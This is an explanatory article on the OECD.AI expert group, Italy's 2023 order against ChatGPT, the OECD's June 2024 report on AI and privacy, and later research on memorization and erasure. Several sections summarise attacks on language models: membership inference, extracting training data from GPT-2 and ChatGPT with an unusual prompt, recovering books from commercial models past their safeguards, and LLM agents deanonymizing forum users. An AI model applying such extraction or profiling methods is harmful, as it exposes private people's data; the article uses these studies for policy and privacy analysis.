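# The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy on generative AI and data protection

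## Italy's order against ChatGPT and the creation of the expert group, 2023 to early 2024

The OECD.AI Expert Group on AI, Data and Privacy is an advisory body of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental organisation that studies public policy and agrees common standards, most of them non-binding. The group started work in early 2024. Its members come from privacy regulation and AI policy, two fields that had long worked separately at the OECD. Its main published work is its contribution to *AI, data governance and privacy*, an OECD report released in summer 2024. A good part of the report concerns generative AI, which produces text, images or sound after training on very large collections of data, much of it from public websites and some of it about people. In spring 2023, when Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT, it became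 urgent for regulators to establish whether privacy law lets developers use this personal information and what rights the people concerned keep.

### The order of 30 March 2023

On 30 March 2023 the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (the Garante), Italy's privacy regulator, ordered the American company OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy through ChatGPT. Its president adopted the order alone under an emergency procedure, and the full board ratified it on 8 April.

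ChatGPT leaked user data ten days before the order. According to OpenAI's account, *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, a server change caused a jump in cancelled requests, and a bug in an open-source library then sometimes sent data left over from a cancelled request to a different user. Some people saw the titles of other users' conversations. The bug may also have exposed the names, email addresses, payment addresses and last four credit card digits of 1.2% of the paying subscribers active during a nine-hour window.

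The Garante confirmed in its closing decision, the *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), that the leak had prompted the inquiry. But its emergency order, *Register of Measures No 112 of 30 March 2023* (2023), does not mention the leak. In the order, the Garante cited press reports about how ChatGPT works and raised objections to the service's normal operation that fixing the bug would not have resolved.

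All of them rest on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main data protection law. It protects personal data, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person, whom the law calls the data subject. Such information is still personal data after it is published, so the law covers a name in an online newspaper just as it covers a name in a bank's files. "Processing" means almost anything done with personal data, including collecting and storing them. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the controller, and it has most of the legal duties.

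The Garante's first objection was that OpenAI had not told ChatGPT's users, or the other people whose data it had collected, what it was doing with their data. The authority cited Article 13 of the GDPR, which, as the lawyers Liguori and Foco (2023) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*, governs data that a controller collects from the data subject. Article 13 fits people whose old forum posts ended up in a training set less well than it fits users typing into a chat window. The GDPR covers data obtained from other sources in Article 14, which the Garante did not cite.

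The complaint with the widest consequences was that the Garante saw no appropriate lawful basis for collecting data to train the algorithms behind ChatGPT. Article 6 allows a controller to process personal data only on one of six grounds, three of which matter here. One is the data subject's consent. Another is necessity for a contract with the data subject, which lets a shop use a customer's address for a delivery without separate permission. The third, legitimate interests, requires no agreement, but the controller must pursue a legitimate aim, the processing must be necessary for that aim, and the data subject's interests and rights must not outweigh the controller's interests. Processing is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well.

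A developer that trains on web pages has no contact with most of the people those pages mention, so it can hardly ask for their consent and has no contract with them. Legitimate interests is the remaining legal ground, but the Garante did not discuss it in its March order. The legal blog Data Protection Report (2023) promptly pointed out this omission. It also noted that the order did not distinguish between using personal data to build a model and entering personal data into a finished one, although the balance of interests might differ between the two.

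Article 5 of the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the Garante observed that the information ChatGPT gave users did not always match the facts. A language model predicts plausible text rather than looking up a record about a person, but the Garante still treated a false sentence about someone as inaccurate processing of that person's data. If that is right, the GDPR's individual rights also apply. These include the right of access, which lets people learn what data a controller holds about them and get a copy, the right to have wrong data corrected and, in many circumstances, the right to have data erased. A company can meet these requests from a customer database by finding the person's record, but OpenAI could not open a model and find an entry for a particular person.

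The two other complaints were narrower. OpenAI's terms reserved ChatGPT for people aged 13 or over, but the company did not check users' ages, so younger children could receive answers unsuitable for them (Article 8 sets the conditions for a child's consent to online services). The Garante also cited Article 25, on data protection by design and by default, which requires a controller to build safeguards into a system from the start. It gave no separate facts for this complaint, but presumably had the missing age check and the missing notices in mind.

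The order was a "temporary limitation" of processing, which Article 58 allows every data protection authority in the EU to impose before its investigation is over. It took effect when OpenAI received it and covered all personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done and to answer the allegations. Defying the order could have brought a fine of €20 million or 4% of its global turnover, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued DPA order blocking OpenAI ChatGPT*, and Italian law added criminal penalties.

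The order had the effect of a ban on ChatGPT in Italy, and newspapers called it one, but its text did not require OpenAI to block its website or to delete or retrain a model. OpenAI chose to comply by closing the service to users in Italy, which stopped the supply of new data from them. The closure did not affect the data on Italians from which the models had already learned. Read literally, the limitation covered that data too, whenever a user in Paris asked ChatGPT about a person in Milan.

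### The April conditions and OpenAI's response

The Garante's board met OpenAI's managers by video on 5 April. In letters over the next two days, OpenAI offered to co-operate and asked the Garante to lift the order. On 11 April the board agreed to suspend it on nine conditions, set out in the Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had to meet seven of them by 30 April.

The Garante told OpenAI to stop relying on its contract with users as the lawful basis for training on their data, and to choose between consent and legitimate interests. It left the choice to the company, under the principle that a controller must assess its own compliance and be able to defend the result. According to its press release on the decision, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante kept the power to review that choice afterwards. The April decision therefore allowed OpenAI to argue that legitimate interests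 justify training, but did not establish that they can.

It also concerned only users' data. The conditions did not specify a legal ground for training on web text about people who had never used ChatGPT, but they did give those people some rights. OpenAI had to publish a notice explaining to users and non-users how it used personal data for training and the logic behind that use. It had to offer non-users a tool for objecting to the use of data about them obtained from third parties, both for training and for running the service. It also had to offer everyone a tool for correcting false statements that ChatGPT generated about them or, where the state of the art made correction impossible, for having their data erased. These tools had to work at least for people connecting from Italy.

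The Garante's remaining requirements concerned children and publicity. OpenAI had to add an age gate before the service reopened, submit a plan for verifying users' ages by 31 May and begin carrying it out by 30 September. By 15 May, it also had to run a campaign on Italian radio and television, in newspapers and online, telling the public that it had probably collected their data for training. OpenAI had to agree the campaign's content with the Garante.

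ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *OpenAI reinstates ChatGPT service in Italy after meeting Garante Privacy's demands* (Paganini, 2023) reproduces the Garante's statement of that day, which lists the changes. OpenAI named legitimate interests as its legal basis for training and kept contract as its basis for providing the service. It published the notice, gave everybody in Europe, users or not, an online form for opting out of training, and let users keep their conversations out of the training data. New users had to enter a date of birth, and existing Italian users had to confirm that they were adults or had a parent's consent. OpenAI said that correcting inaccurate information was technically impossible for the time being, and offered to erase it instead. The Garante's conditions already allowed this, so OpenAI could comply without being able to make corrections.

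It is unclear how much the forms achieved. The law firm Lewis Silkin tried the objection form and reported in *At the speed of AI* (2023) that the link worked but that nobody outside could tell what happened after a person opted out. The firm also asked whether OpenAI had had a valid basis for using the data it had already used, and whether a deletion request would now reach that data. The April conditions resolved neither question. In May OpenAI told the Garante that its training data came from the public internet, licensed material, users and hired trainers, and that it had left out the dark web and sites holding large volumes of personal data. Those exclusions reduce the amount of personal data in a training set but do not bring it close to zero.

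After ChatGPT reopened in Italy, OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview as its information campaign. The Garante objected strongly that the company had not agreed the content with it first. The investigation continued for another year and a half and ended in a fine, which OpenAI challenged in court.

### Other authorities and the joint statements

Italy's order was the first in the EU against a major generative AI service, though in February the Garante had stopped a smaller chatbot, the "virtual friend" Replika, from processing Italians' data. Canada's federal privacy commissioner then opened a joint investigation of ChatGPT with the authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. Brazil's regulator also took up the matter, Japan's warned OpenAI in June 2023, and South Korea's fined it in July over the March leak. The European Data Protection Board, where the EU's authorities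 agree on common positions, discussed the Italian order and set up a task force on ChatGPT, as Privacy Laws & Business reported in *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*.

Regulators also began to issue joint statements. On 21 June 2023 the privacy authorities of the G7 countries published one on generative AI, which Drake, Peets and colleagues (2023) describe in *UK and G7 Privacy Authorities Warn of Privacy Risks*. The authorities raised most of the same concerns as Italy: legal authority for training (especially on children's data), accuracy, transparency, and people's ability to exercise their rights. They also wanted protection against attacks that extract personal data from the training set, a clear division of responsibility among the companies in the supply chain, and collection limited to what a task needs.

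On 24 August, twelve privacy authorities published a statement on web scraping, the automated copying of content from websites. They belonged to a working group of the Global Privacy Assembly, the worldwide network of privacy regulators. The Assembly itself did not adopt the statement, though people sometimes attribute it to the whole body. The authorities said that privacy law still protects personal data on publicly accessible pages. They directed most of their demands at social media companies and other websites, which they expected to protect users against unlawful scraping. The statement gave AI developers little guidance on when they could scrape lawfully.

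The full Assembly adopted a resolution on generative AI on 20 October, endorsing nine principles, beginning with lawful basis. According to the OECD report, the Assembly considered massive and indiscriminate collection of training data hard to reconcile with two rules found throughout privacy law, which limit collection to what the purpose requires and bar reuse for an incompatible purpose. The resolution acknowledged this central difficulty more openly than the earlier texts had. It also provided for follow-up, which according to the Global Privacy Assembly's *AIWG Annual Report 2025* (2025) included an interim report on members' work on generative AI, due at the Assembly's 47th meeting.

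By the end of 2023, the privacy regulators largely agreed on their concerns but had said much less about what developers should do. Meanwhile, AI policymakers were drafting their own rules.

### The expert group

The OECD had a stake in both sets of rules. It adopted its Privacy Guidelines in 1980, revised them in 2013, and describes them as the global minimum standard for privacy. They are not legally binding, but data protection laws around the world build on them. Their eight basic principles overlap with the rules at issue in the Italian case. Organisations should collect personal data by lawful and fair means and, where appropriate, with the data subject's knowledge or consent. The data should be relevant and accurate. Organisations should state their purpose when they collect the data and limit later uses to compatible ones. They should also keep the data secure, be open about their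 practices, and be accountable for following the other principles. The Individual Participation Principle gives people the right to see and challenge data about them, and to have the data corrected or erased if the challenge succeeds. The Guidelines have no closed list of lawful bases like the one in the GDPR, so the OECD has no single rule to interpret on that subject, and national laws differ.

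In 2019 the OECD also adopted a Recommendation on AI, with principles for trustworthy AI. When the OECD reviewed its Privacy Guidelines in 2021, experts complained that most sets of AI principles mention privacy only in general terms and never connect it to what AI systems can do. The governments that adhere to the Guidelines agreed that this was a problem, but they valued the technology-neutral wording of the privacy principles and decided not to amend them. They left the matter to future guidance under the AI Recommendation. The release of ChatGPT a year later made that guidance much more urgent.

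The task fell within the remit of two OECD bodies, the Working Party on Artificial Intelligence Governance and the Working Party on Data Governance and Privacy. Government delegates sit on both, and both report to the OECD's Digital Policy Committee. The expert group instead belongs to the OECD.AI Network of Experts, a pool of specialists who advise the organisation, and brings the two policy communities together. The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) announced the group's launch on 21 February 2024 in *OECD launches group focused on AI, data, privacy collaborations* (2024).

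Three people chaired the expert group when the 2024 report came out. Reuven Eidelman was head of legal at Israel's Privacy Protection Authority. Denise Wong came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and was also deputy commissioner of the country's data protection commission. Clara Neppel led the European operations of the IEEE, an engineers' association that also writes technical standards. The steering group advising them consisted of Yordanka Ivanova of the European Commission, Kari Laumann of the Norwegian data protection authority, Winston Maxwell of the engineering school Télécom Paris, and Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy organisation. Neither the Garante nor any AI company was represented among the chairs or in the steering group. According to the OECD's page *AI, Data & Privacy*, the wider membership includes data protection authorities,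 policymakers, industry, civil society and academia.

The chairs described modest aims in interviews for IAPP's *OECD privacy, AI leaders come together to bridge gaps*. Maxwell said that colleagues were writing papers on AI, fairness and privacy without knowing that regulators and courts had already dealt with many of the same problems, and wanted the two sides to share a vocabulary. Neppel cited transparency as a principle that is widely accepted but hard to apply, and asked how a developer could achieve it "without serious implications on privacy". Eidelman wanted to define the limits of privacy law, saying that "not all required AI regulation is privacy related". Wong spoke of examining existing laws to find their limits, so that people could use the data they need within them.

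The group has no legal power to make rules, investigate companies or, as the Garante did, order one to stop processing data. The OECD describes the group's job as supplying governments with insights. Members of the OECD Secretariat, rather than the group, led the drafting of the 2024 report, with Maxwell as a major contributor. The two working parties oversaw the report, and the Digital Policy Committee approved it on 20 June 2024. In the foreword, the report is described as "informed by" the group's contributions.

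The project may well be older than the group. The report's document number, DSTI/CDEP/AIGO/DGP(2023)1/FINAL, dates from 2023 and contains the abbreviations of both working parties, but according to the report the group was created in 2024. Most likely, the working parties already had the paper on their programme in 2023, the year of the Italian order, and the experts joined after work had begun. The number is weak evidence, since the foreword gives no starting date, but it is another reason not to read every sentence of the report as the group's opinion.

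## What the June 2024 report says about generative AI and personal data

The OECD published *AI, data governance and privacy* on 26 June 2024. The Secretariat drafted the report, drawing on the expert group's contributions. The reference list includes access dates in October and November 2023 for some web sources, which makes it more likely that the work began before the group existed.

The first chapter is mostly about generative AI. The second compares the OECD's AI principles with its privacy principles, and its part on fairness and human rights also discusses lawful basis and the quantity of training data. The OECD's view of scraping is split between the two chapters.

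### Training on public data

Many developers rely on public sources for training data, which often contain information about people. The OECD report states that the accessibility of data "does not automatically mean that it is free to be collected". The Privacy Guidelines and national laws apply to training as they do to any other processing. Collection must be lawful and fair, the data subject must know about it, and later uses must not be incompatible with the original purpose. People who shared their data for one use did not necessarily agree to its use in training AI models.

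The knowledge requirement is the hardest to meet, and the report overstates it. The OECD's Guidelines call for the data subject's knowledge or consent "where appropriate", but the report's paraphrase omits those two words. Nearly all scraping would break the rule as paraphrased, whereas under the original wording a developer can argue that notice was not appropriate for millions of people it had no means of contacting. In the OECD's *Six crucial policy considerations for AI, data governance, and privacy*, a blog post about the report, Secretariat staff concede that informing people in advance can be impossible.

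Privacy laws also require data minimisation, meaning an organisation should process only the personal data it needs for its purpose. The rule is implicit in the Privacy Guidelines and explicit in the GDPR and California's privacy law. According to the report, AI companies have assumed that they need extensive data, and this may conflict with minimisation because a developer may not know beforehand which personal data a system will require.

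Citing the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, the report says that data minimization neither bans the use of personal data nor caps it at a particular volume. The right amount depends on the system and its objectives. Developers should decide on the purpose by the time they collect the data, then consider whether less data would achieve it. The report recommends putting quality ahead of quantity, since better data can improve a model's accuracy more than additional data can.

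This advice suits a narrow system. A hospital building a tool to read chest X-rays, for example, can list the data it needs and leave out patients' addresses. The advice is much harder to apply to a model meant to answer questions about anything, because almost any web page is relevant to that purpose. On this problem, the report cites guidance from the CNIL, France's data protection authority. Under that guidance, a developer that knows from the start how people will use a system can usually treat development and deployment as serving one purpose. A developer of a foundation model, which others will adapt to many tasks, must instead state a sufficiently precise purpose for the development stage. The CNIL gives examples of such purposes, but the OECD report does not reproduce them.

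The report also supports giving developers more data. It says that generative models need substantial and diverse training data, from as many countries as possible, to perform well and to limit bias, and it raises concerns about new barriers to moving data across borders. This is reasonable, since a model trained mainly on American text will presumably serve people elsewhere less well. But broader collection takes in more people's personal data, and the report does not explain how to weigh the benefits against privacy. Its discussion of robustness returns to this conflict and concludes that it needs more analysis.

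The report describes privacy-enhancing technologies as promising. Federated learning trains a model on data that stay with the organisations holding them. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change the result. Synthetic data imitate the statistical properties of real data. The report acknowledges that synthetic data can still expose people in the original dataset, and that models trained on large amounts of synthetic data can deteriorate. These methods may reduce the harm from a given dataset, but they do not determine whether the developer had the right to collect it.

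### Memorization and inference

A model memorizes training data when it stores the data in its parameters in a form that someone can later recover. The OECD report covers memorization in one sentence, in a passage about transparency. It says that because models can "memorise" significant volumes of training data, large language models pose a particular risk that companies will collect, use and reuse personal data without people's knowledge. The report gives no figures and does not explain how the data can be recovered.

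Their source is *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* by Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), which makes an argument about privacy and summarises other researchers' experiments but reports none of its own. In one of those experiments, an attack on the largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recovered a person's full name, address and phone number. In another, researchers attacked models trained on clinical notes from which names had supposedly been removed. When the output contained a patient's name, it also contained one of that patient's true medical conditions more than 4% of the time. The OECD's reference list omits the original GPT-2 experiment of 2021 and the 2023 experiment in which researchers extracted training data from ChatGPT. The second omission is more surprising because so much of the report concerns ChatGPT.

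The drafters also leave out Brown and colleagues' conclusion that developers should train language models only on text that people explicitly meant for public use, a much more radical position than anything in the report. Public access alone is not enough, because the writer of a post may have meant it only for acquaintances or may have revealed someone else's secrets. Consent does not solve the problem either. Suppose Alice tells Bob about her divorce and Bob mentions it to Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves her secret in Bob's, and she cannot consent on behalf of everyone who has written about her. The researchers doubt that differential privacy is enough for the same reason, because it protects individual records and a secret may be spread over many. The drafters recommend differential privacy elsewhere without mentioning this criticism.

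The report uses its second source less accurately. It states that removing identifying details does not scale to very large datasets, and that training data can sometimes be reconstructed and de-anonymized by studying a model's behaviour. It cites *ML-Leaks* (Salem, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) for this, but that paper tested membership inference, a narrower attack in which the attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the developer used it for training.

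The attack works because a model tends to be more confident about examples it was trained on. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, compares its confidence on examples inside and outside its training set, and trains a second program to tell the two patterns apart. The attacker then runs this program on the real model's answers to identify its training records. On CIFAR-100, a standard collection of labelled images, 95% of the records the program flagged were training records, and it found 95% of all the training records in the test. Salem and colleagues used eight datasets and also got good results on several of them without a substitute model, by setting a threshold on the model's confidence.

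Membership in a training set can be sensitive. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learned that a person's record was in the training set would also learn the diagnosis. But the attacker does not get the record out of the model, so the experiment is poor evidence for reconstruction. It also tested classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, and the one trained on CIFAR-100 was only 22% accurate. The attack depends heavily on overfitting, which occurs when a model fits its training examples too closely. Dropout, a common remedy that randomly disables connections during training, cut both figures to about 60%.

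The third source is by far the strongest, but it is about inference, not memorization. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested what a model can infer about a stranger from text it is given. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles, written between 2012 and early 2016, and labelled them by hand for eight attributes: age, sex, education, occupation, relationship status, location, place of birth and income. Nine models then guessed the same attributes from the comments. GPT-4, the best of them, matched the human label with its first guess 85.5% of the time and with one of its first three guesses 95.2%. It did best on sex (97.8%) and worst on income (62.5%). The researchers estimated that using a model cost a hundredth as much as human labelling and took 1/240 of the time.

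Small clues can reveal where a writer lives. Someone who complains about waiting for a "hook turn" on the way to work probably lives in Melbourne, where drivers make that manoeuvre. Such clues limit how much anonymization helps. After a commercial tool had removed every place name it could detect, GPT-4 still identified the location correctly about 55% of the time, down from about 86%.

These percentages measure how often the models agreed with human labellers, whose labels the Reddit users did not confirm. The comments came from forums chosen because people there tend to reveal personal details, so an average user may be harder to profile. Still, unlike the models, the labellers could see which forum a comment came from and could search the web.

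Staab and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorized the comments. They gave several models the first part of 720 longer comments and compared the continuations with the originals. Apart from a few web addresses, well-known jokes and similar material, the models did not reproduce them. The privacy risk therefore came from what the models could infer, and it could affect people whose data was not in any training set. A developer could remove every name from its training data and still release a model that profiles strangers. Erasing training data would not protect those people, and neither would a ban on scraping for training, because a user of the finished model may be the one who scrapes their posts. The OECD's drafters describe the finding accurately but mainly use it to warn about bias and discrimination.

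Studies from 2026 make the 2023 figures look modest. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, gave AI agents descriptions of 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News, with direct identifiers removed, and let them search the web. The agents named 67% of the users correctly, and 90% of the names they gave were right, at a cost of $1 to $4 per person. The researchers warn that these users were easier targets than most because they had all once linked their real identities to their accounts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, started from little more than a name and an affiliation and built personal profiles with over 90% factual accuracy, each in under ten minutes and for less than $3. In law, personal data include information about people who are identifiable but not yet identified, so the easier it becomes to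 identify who wrote a pseudonymous post, the stronger the case for treating the post as personal data.

### Access, correction and erasure

The June 2024 report says the Individual Participation Principle, which covers access, correction and erasure, appears to be "in tension" with generative AI for two practical reasons. Correcting or deleting data after training may require the developer to retrain the model, which is expensive. The developer must also find the data first, which is hard when they are scattered through unstructured text from the internet and not indexed by person.

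The OECD report also discusses "hallucinations", the plausible falsehoods that models produce. It attributes them to interactions with users and to feedback loops that degrade a model over time. That is at best a partial explanation, since a language model can invent a criminal record for someone on the day of its release. The report asks whether people have a right to correction or deletion when a model makes a false statement about them, and whether the developer should have to delete the entire model if correction is impossible in practice.

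The report answers neither question and concludes that it is still difficult to see how privacy law applies to AI models. Italy's Garante had already taken a position on the first question in April 2023, when it told OpenAI to correct false statements about people or, if that was not possible, to erase their data. The report mentions the Italian case twice but does not use it on this point.

Their second question also goes straight from correcting one sentence to destroying a whole model. A false statement may not correspond to anything in the training data, in which case there is nothing to delete, but a developer might stop the model from repeating it by filtering the output. Deleting the model is a more natural remedy when the developer had no right to the data. In an example from the report's third chapter, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, obtained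 an order requiring Amazon to delete videos that its Ring cameras had collected before 2018, along with any "work products" derived from them. That phrase seems broad enough to include a trained model. The drafters list the case among enforcement actions and do not connect it with their question.

### Legitimate interests

The report takes its firmest position on lawful basis. It says that most privacy laws offer several legal grounds for processing personal data, but that in practice legitimate interests "is the one which is considered the most suitable" for generative AI. It does not say who considers it so, and it cites no source. It then summarises the usual test for that ground and adds that striking the balance it requires can be complex.

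The report's third chapter contains evidence against the claim. When South Korea's authority fined OpenAI in July 2023, it also listed the absence of consent among the company's failures to comply with Korean law. Japan's authority warned the company not to collect sensitive personal data from users or other people without consent. Canada's federal investigation followed a complaint that ChatGPT was processing personal data without consent.

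These cases are not equally strong evidence. The Canadian authorities were still investigating when the report came out, and it lists no finding from them on consent. Japan's warning concerned sensitive data, which many laws treat more strictly, so it does not show that ordinary data required consent. The Korean finding is a real counterexample, although the OECD's summary does not specify whether the missing consent concerned users' conversations, scraped text or both.

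The report's treatment of legitimate interests is best defended as a comparison of the available legal grounds, not a description of every country's law. Consent and contract are out of reach for scraped text, which leaves legitimate interests wherever the law recognises it, and OpenAI chose that ground in April 2023. This is a fair account of European practice, but it shows only that the other grounds fit worse, not that scraping for training passes the legitimate interests test. It also doesn't help a company in a country whose law relies mainly on consent. The report notes elsewhere that the UK regulator opened a consultation in January 2024 that covered the lawful basis for scraping, so it could at least have made clear that the matter was unsettled.

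### Two meanings of privacy and fairness

The report is more original on the meaning of "privacy". According to the OECD, people who work on AI policy tend to use the word for the personal information in training datasets and the risk that a model will leak or infer it. People who work on privacy law use it much more broadly, to include openness about processing, fair treatment, individual rights and oversight by a regulator. A model that never leaks a phone number may therefore be private in the first sense and still break privacy law.

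"Fairness" causes even more trouble. In AI research, it usually concerns a system's results for different groups. The report gives the example of a facial recognition system that makes more mistakes with people who wear glasses, a technical defect that few people would call unfair. Researchers do call the system unfair if it makes more mistakes with women or dark-skinned people, because those groups have suffered discrimination. Researchers have several mathematical definitions of fairness, such as equal outcomes and equal opportunity, and some are incompatible.

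In privacy law, fairness has more to do with how an organisation behaves. It should handle people's data in ways they would reasonably expect, avoid deceiving them, and consider how the processing might harm them. Discrimination is one of several kinds of unfairness, and a powerful company may owe extra duties to people who have little power to bargain with it. French has separate words for some of these ideas, using *équité* for fairness as AI researchers understand it and *loyauté*, or good faith, for part of the legal meaning.

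The difference between what AI developers and privacy lawyers mean by "fair" can lead a company to break the law. Suppose engineers are asked to make a recruitment model fair, and they equalize its error rates for men and women. If the company trained the model on old forum posts whose writers had no reason to expect such a use, the processing may still be unfair under privacy law, whatever the error rates. A lawyer can make the opposite mistake by approving an honest privacy notice for a model that rejects women more often. The drafters also warn that AI developers may treat privacy as a box to tick. According to the OECD blog post, these differences in terminology create uncertainty about compliance.

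### A mapping exercise and its limits

The report can be criticised for repeatedly recommending coordination while giving developers little guidance on practical decisions, such as whether to scrape a forum. Each part of the second chapter closes with a "key policy consideration", and most of these advise the AI and privacy communities to learn from each other or to co-operate. On fairness and privacy, the advice is that all aspects "merit close coordination".

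The report aims to compare the two sets of principles, take stock of national initiatives and suggest areas for collaboration, rather than provide a compliance manual. It labels its tables of terms and common interests as preliminary. IAPP similarly described the expert group's main goal as showing where the two fields already connect. The report is useful as a first overview, especially on fairness. According to the report, the group could later produce practical resources for AI companies and regulators, develop common guidance and study particular sectors such as health, employment and finance.

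The defence is weaker for the OECD's conclusion, in the introduction, that developments in AI are "mainly compatible with" privacy rules and can even reinforce them. This is a substantive finding, and the rest of the report does not support it, because it leaves open how mass data collection fits with minimization, whether people can have false statements corrected, and what should happen to a model that nobody can correct.

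## Memorized personal data, access and erasure: research and rulings to 2026

The OECD's June 2024 report left open whether people can have their data corrected or deleted once a model has been trained on it. The answer depends partly on how much personal data models memorize and how easily someone can extract it.

### How researchers measure memorization

To test for memorization, researchers usually give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it reproduces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines this test precisely by splitting a passage into an opening *p*, which is *k* tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes), and a continuation *s*. The continuation is extractable with *k* tokens of context if the model, given *p* and choosing the most probable next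 token at every step, produces *s* exactly. For example, if a training page contained "My phone number is 555-6789", the researchers would enter "My phone number is" and check whether the model produced "555-6789".

They tried this on four sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of models trained on the Pile, a public 825-gigabyte dataset. Each continuation was 50 tokens long, or about 25 words. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points to the share of passages a model could complete. Passages that occurred often in the data were much easier to extract than rare ones. The largest model completed 33% of the passages after an opening of 50 tokens and 65% after one of 450. The researchers deliberately picked many repeated passages, so these figures show how memorization grows but don't measure how much of the Pile a model stores. They estimated that the largest model stores at least 1%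 of it.

Repetition matters because training adjusts a model's parameters each time a passage appears, making each next token in that passage more probable. A larger model also has more parameters in which to store details specific to a single passage. A GPT-Neo model completed 40% of the passages tested, while a GPT-2 model of similar size, trained on other web text, completed about 6% of the same passages, so general skill at predicting text does not explain the results.

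Removing duplicates from the training data should therefore reduce memorization, but estimates of the benefit vary widely. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) reports a reduction of up to tenfold. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on deduplicated data leaked about as much as versions trained without deduplication, and attributed this to a deduplication method that was too coarse.

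### The GPT-2 and ChatGPT experiments

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) showed in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that an attacker can extract memorized text without prompting the model with openings from its training data, which outsiders usually don't have. They had GPT-2 generate 600,000 pieces of text and ranked these by signs of memorization, such as GPT-2 assigning high probability to text that a smaller model predicted poorly. They then checked 1,800 candidates through web searches and with OpenAI's help, and confirmed 604 as memorized. Of these, 46 named individuals outside the news, and 32 included contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses.

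Some of the text GPT-2 had memorized had since disappeared from the web, so taking a page down does not remove its contents from a model that has already learned them. GPT-2 also combined memorized fragments into false statements. One output described a real 2013 murder but attributed it to a victim of the 2016 Orlando nightclub shooting.

In 2023 Nasr and colleagues tested ChatGPT, which leaked almost nothing in response to ordinary prompts. They found an unusual instruction that made it abandon its conversational style, and compared the resulting text with nine terabytes of public web data. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Of 15,000 outputs from the attack that they examined, 16.9% contained personal details that matched the web data. That percentage does not apply to normal conversations. The researchers knew of no other commercial model with the same weakness.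 They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing.

In a follow-up test that matters more for erasure, the researchers gave ChatGPT the openings of 1,000 passages that it had already leaked. It completed only 3.5% of them, while a related model without the conversational training completed 75%. OpenAI's later training had made the memorized text harder to extract but had not removed it. If a developer asks its chatbot ordinary questions and finds no personal data, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has not memorized any.

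### Tests on personal data, 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments concerned text of any kind, but Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, tested email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses, which identify devices on the internet. They estimated that the Pile contains 12.6 million email addresses. After verifying 483 items by hand, they gave models from the Pythia family up to 80 tokens of the text preceding each one. The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly, and the smallest 2.7%. Email addresses were reproduced most often, at nearly 20% for the largest model, compared with 3% to 5% for phone numbers. *Private Memorization Editing* (2025) reports a similar figure of about 16% for email addresses in GPT-J, the largest GPT-Neo model.

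Some apparent memorization of personal data may be guesswork. If the prompt mentions an Anna Berg, a model can produce anna.berg@gmail.com without having seen the address. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of each email address or phone number already appeared in the prompt, using three multilingual models and 32 languages. In the largest model, the overlap averaged 90% for the email addresses it got right and 50% for those it got wrong. On prompts with an overlap below half, the success rate fell almost to zero. With strong enough cues, the models also produced addresses that were not in their training data.

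This is a serious criticism of Subramani and colleagues, who did not control for such cues, so 13.6% is probably too high as a measure of memorization. But guesswork can't explain the whole difference. The largest model that Luo and colleagues tested completed only about 1% of email addresses even before they removed the easy prompts, so the models and their training data must differ in other ways. Removing prompts with strong cues also excludes memorized addresses that happen to be based on their owners' names. Luo and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not try specialised attacks. The distinction between guessing and memorization matters a great deal for whether the model stores the address, though it may not matter much to the person concerned, since a correct guess discloses the address either way.

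All these models are small and old by the standards of 2026. The best evidence on commercial products concerns books. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, 2026) recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly complete books once its safeguards had failed, while GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4%. A famous novel presumably appears many times in web data, so the result does not apply to a phone number posted once. It does show that a model with commercial safeguards can still contain a great deal of memorized text.

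### Does a model contain personal data?

A developer's duties towards the people in its training data depend on whether the model itself contains personal data. In July 2024, less than three weeks after the OECD report came out, Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) argued in a discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), that it does not. The authority reasoned that the name Mia Müller is split into the tokens "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and that the model keeps only numbers describing how such fragments relate to one another. It contrasted these numbers with identifiers that the EU's Court of Justice has treated as personal data, such as IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers. Those identifiers point to a particular person or to something the person owns, whereas a strong link between "Mü" and "ller" reflects a pattern in the German language.

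HmbBfDI knew about extraction attacks but doubted that they changed the legal result. Under EU case law, data are personal only if someone can identify the individual by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. An attack takes expertise, requires training data to verify the output, and may be a crime in Germany. The authority argued that the $200 in the ChatGPT experiment paid for the queries but not for the researchers' time or their nine terabytes of comparison text. It concluded that the rights of access, correction and erasure apply to a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not to the model.

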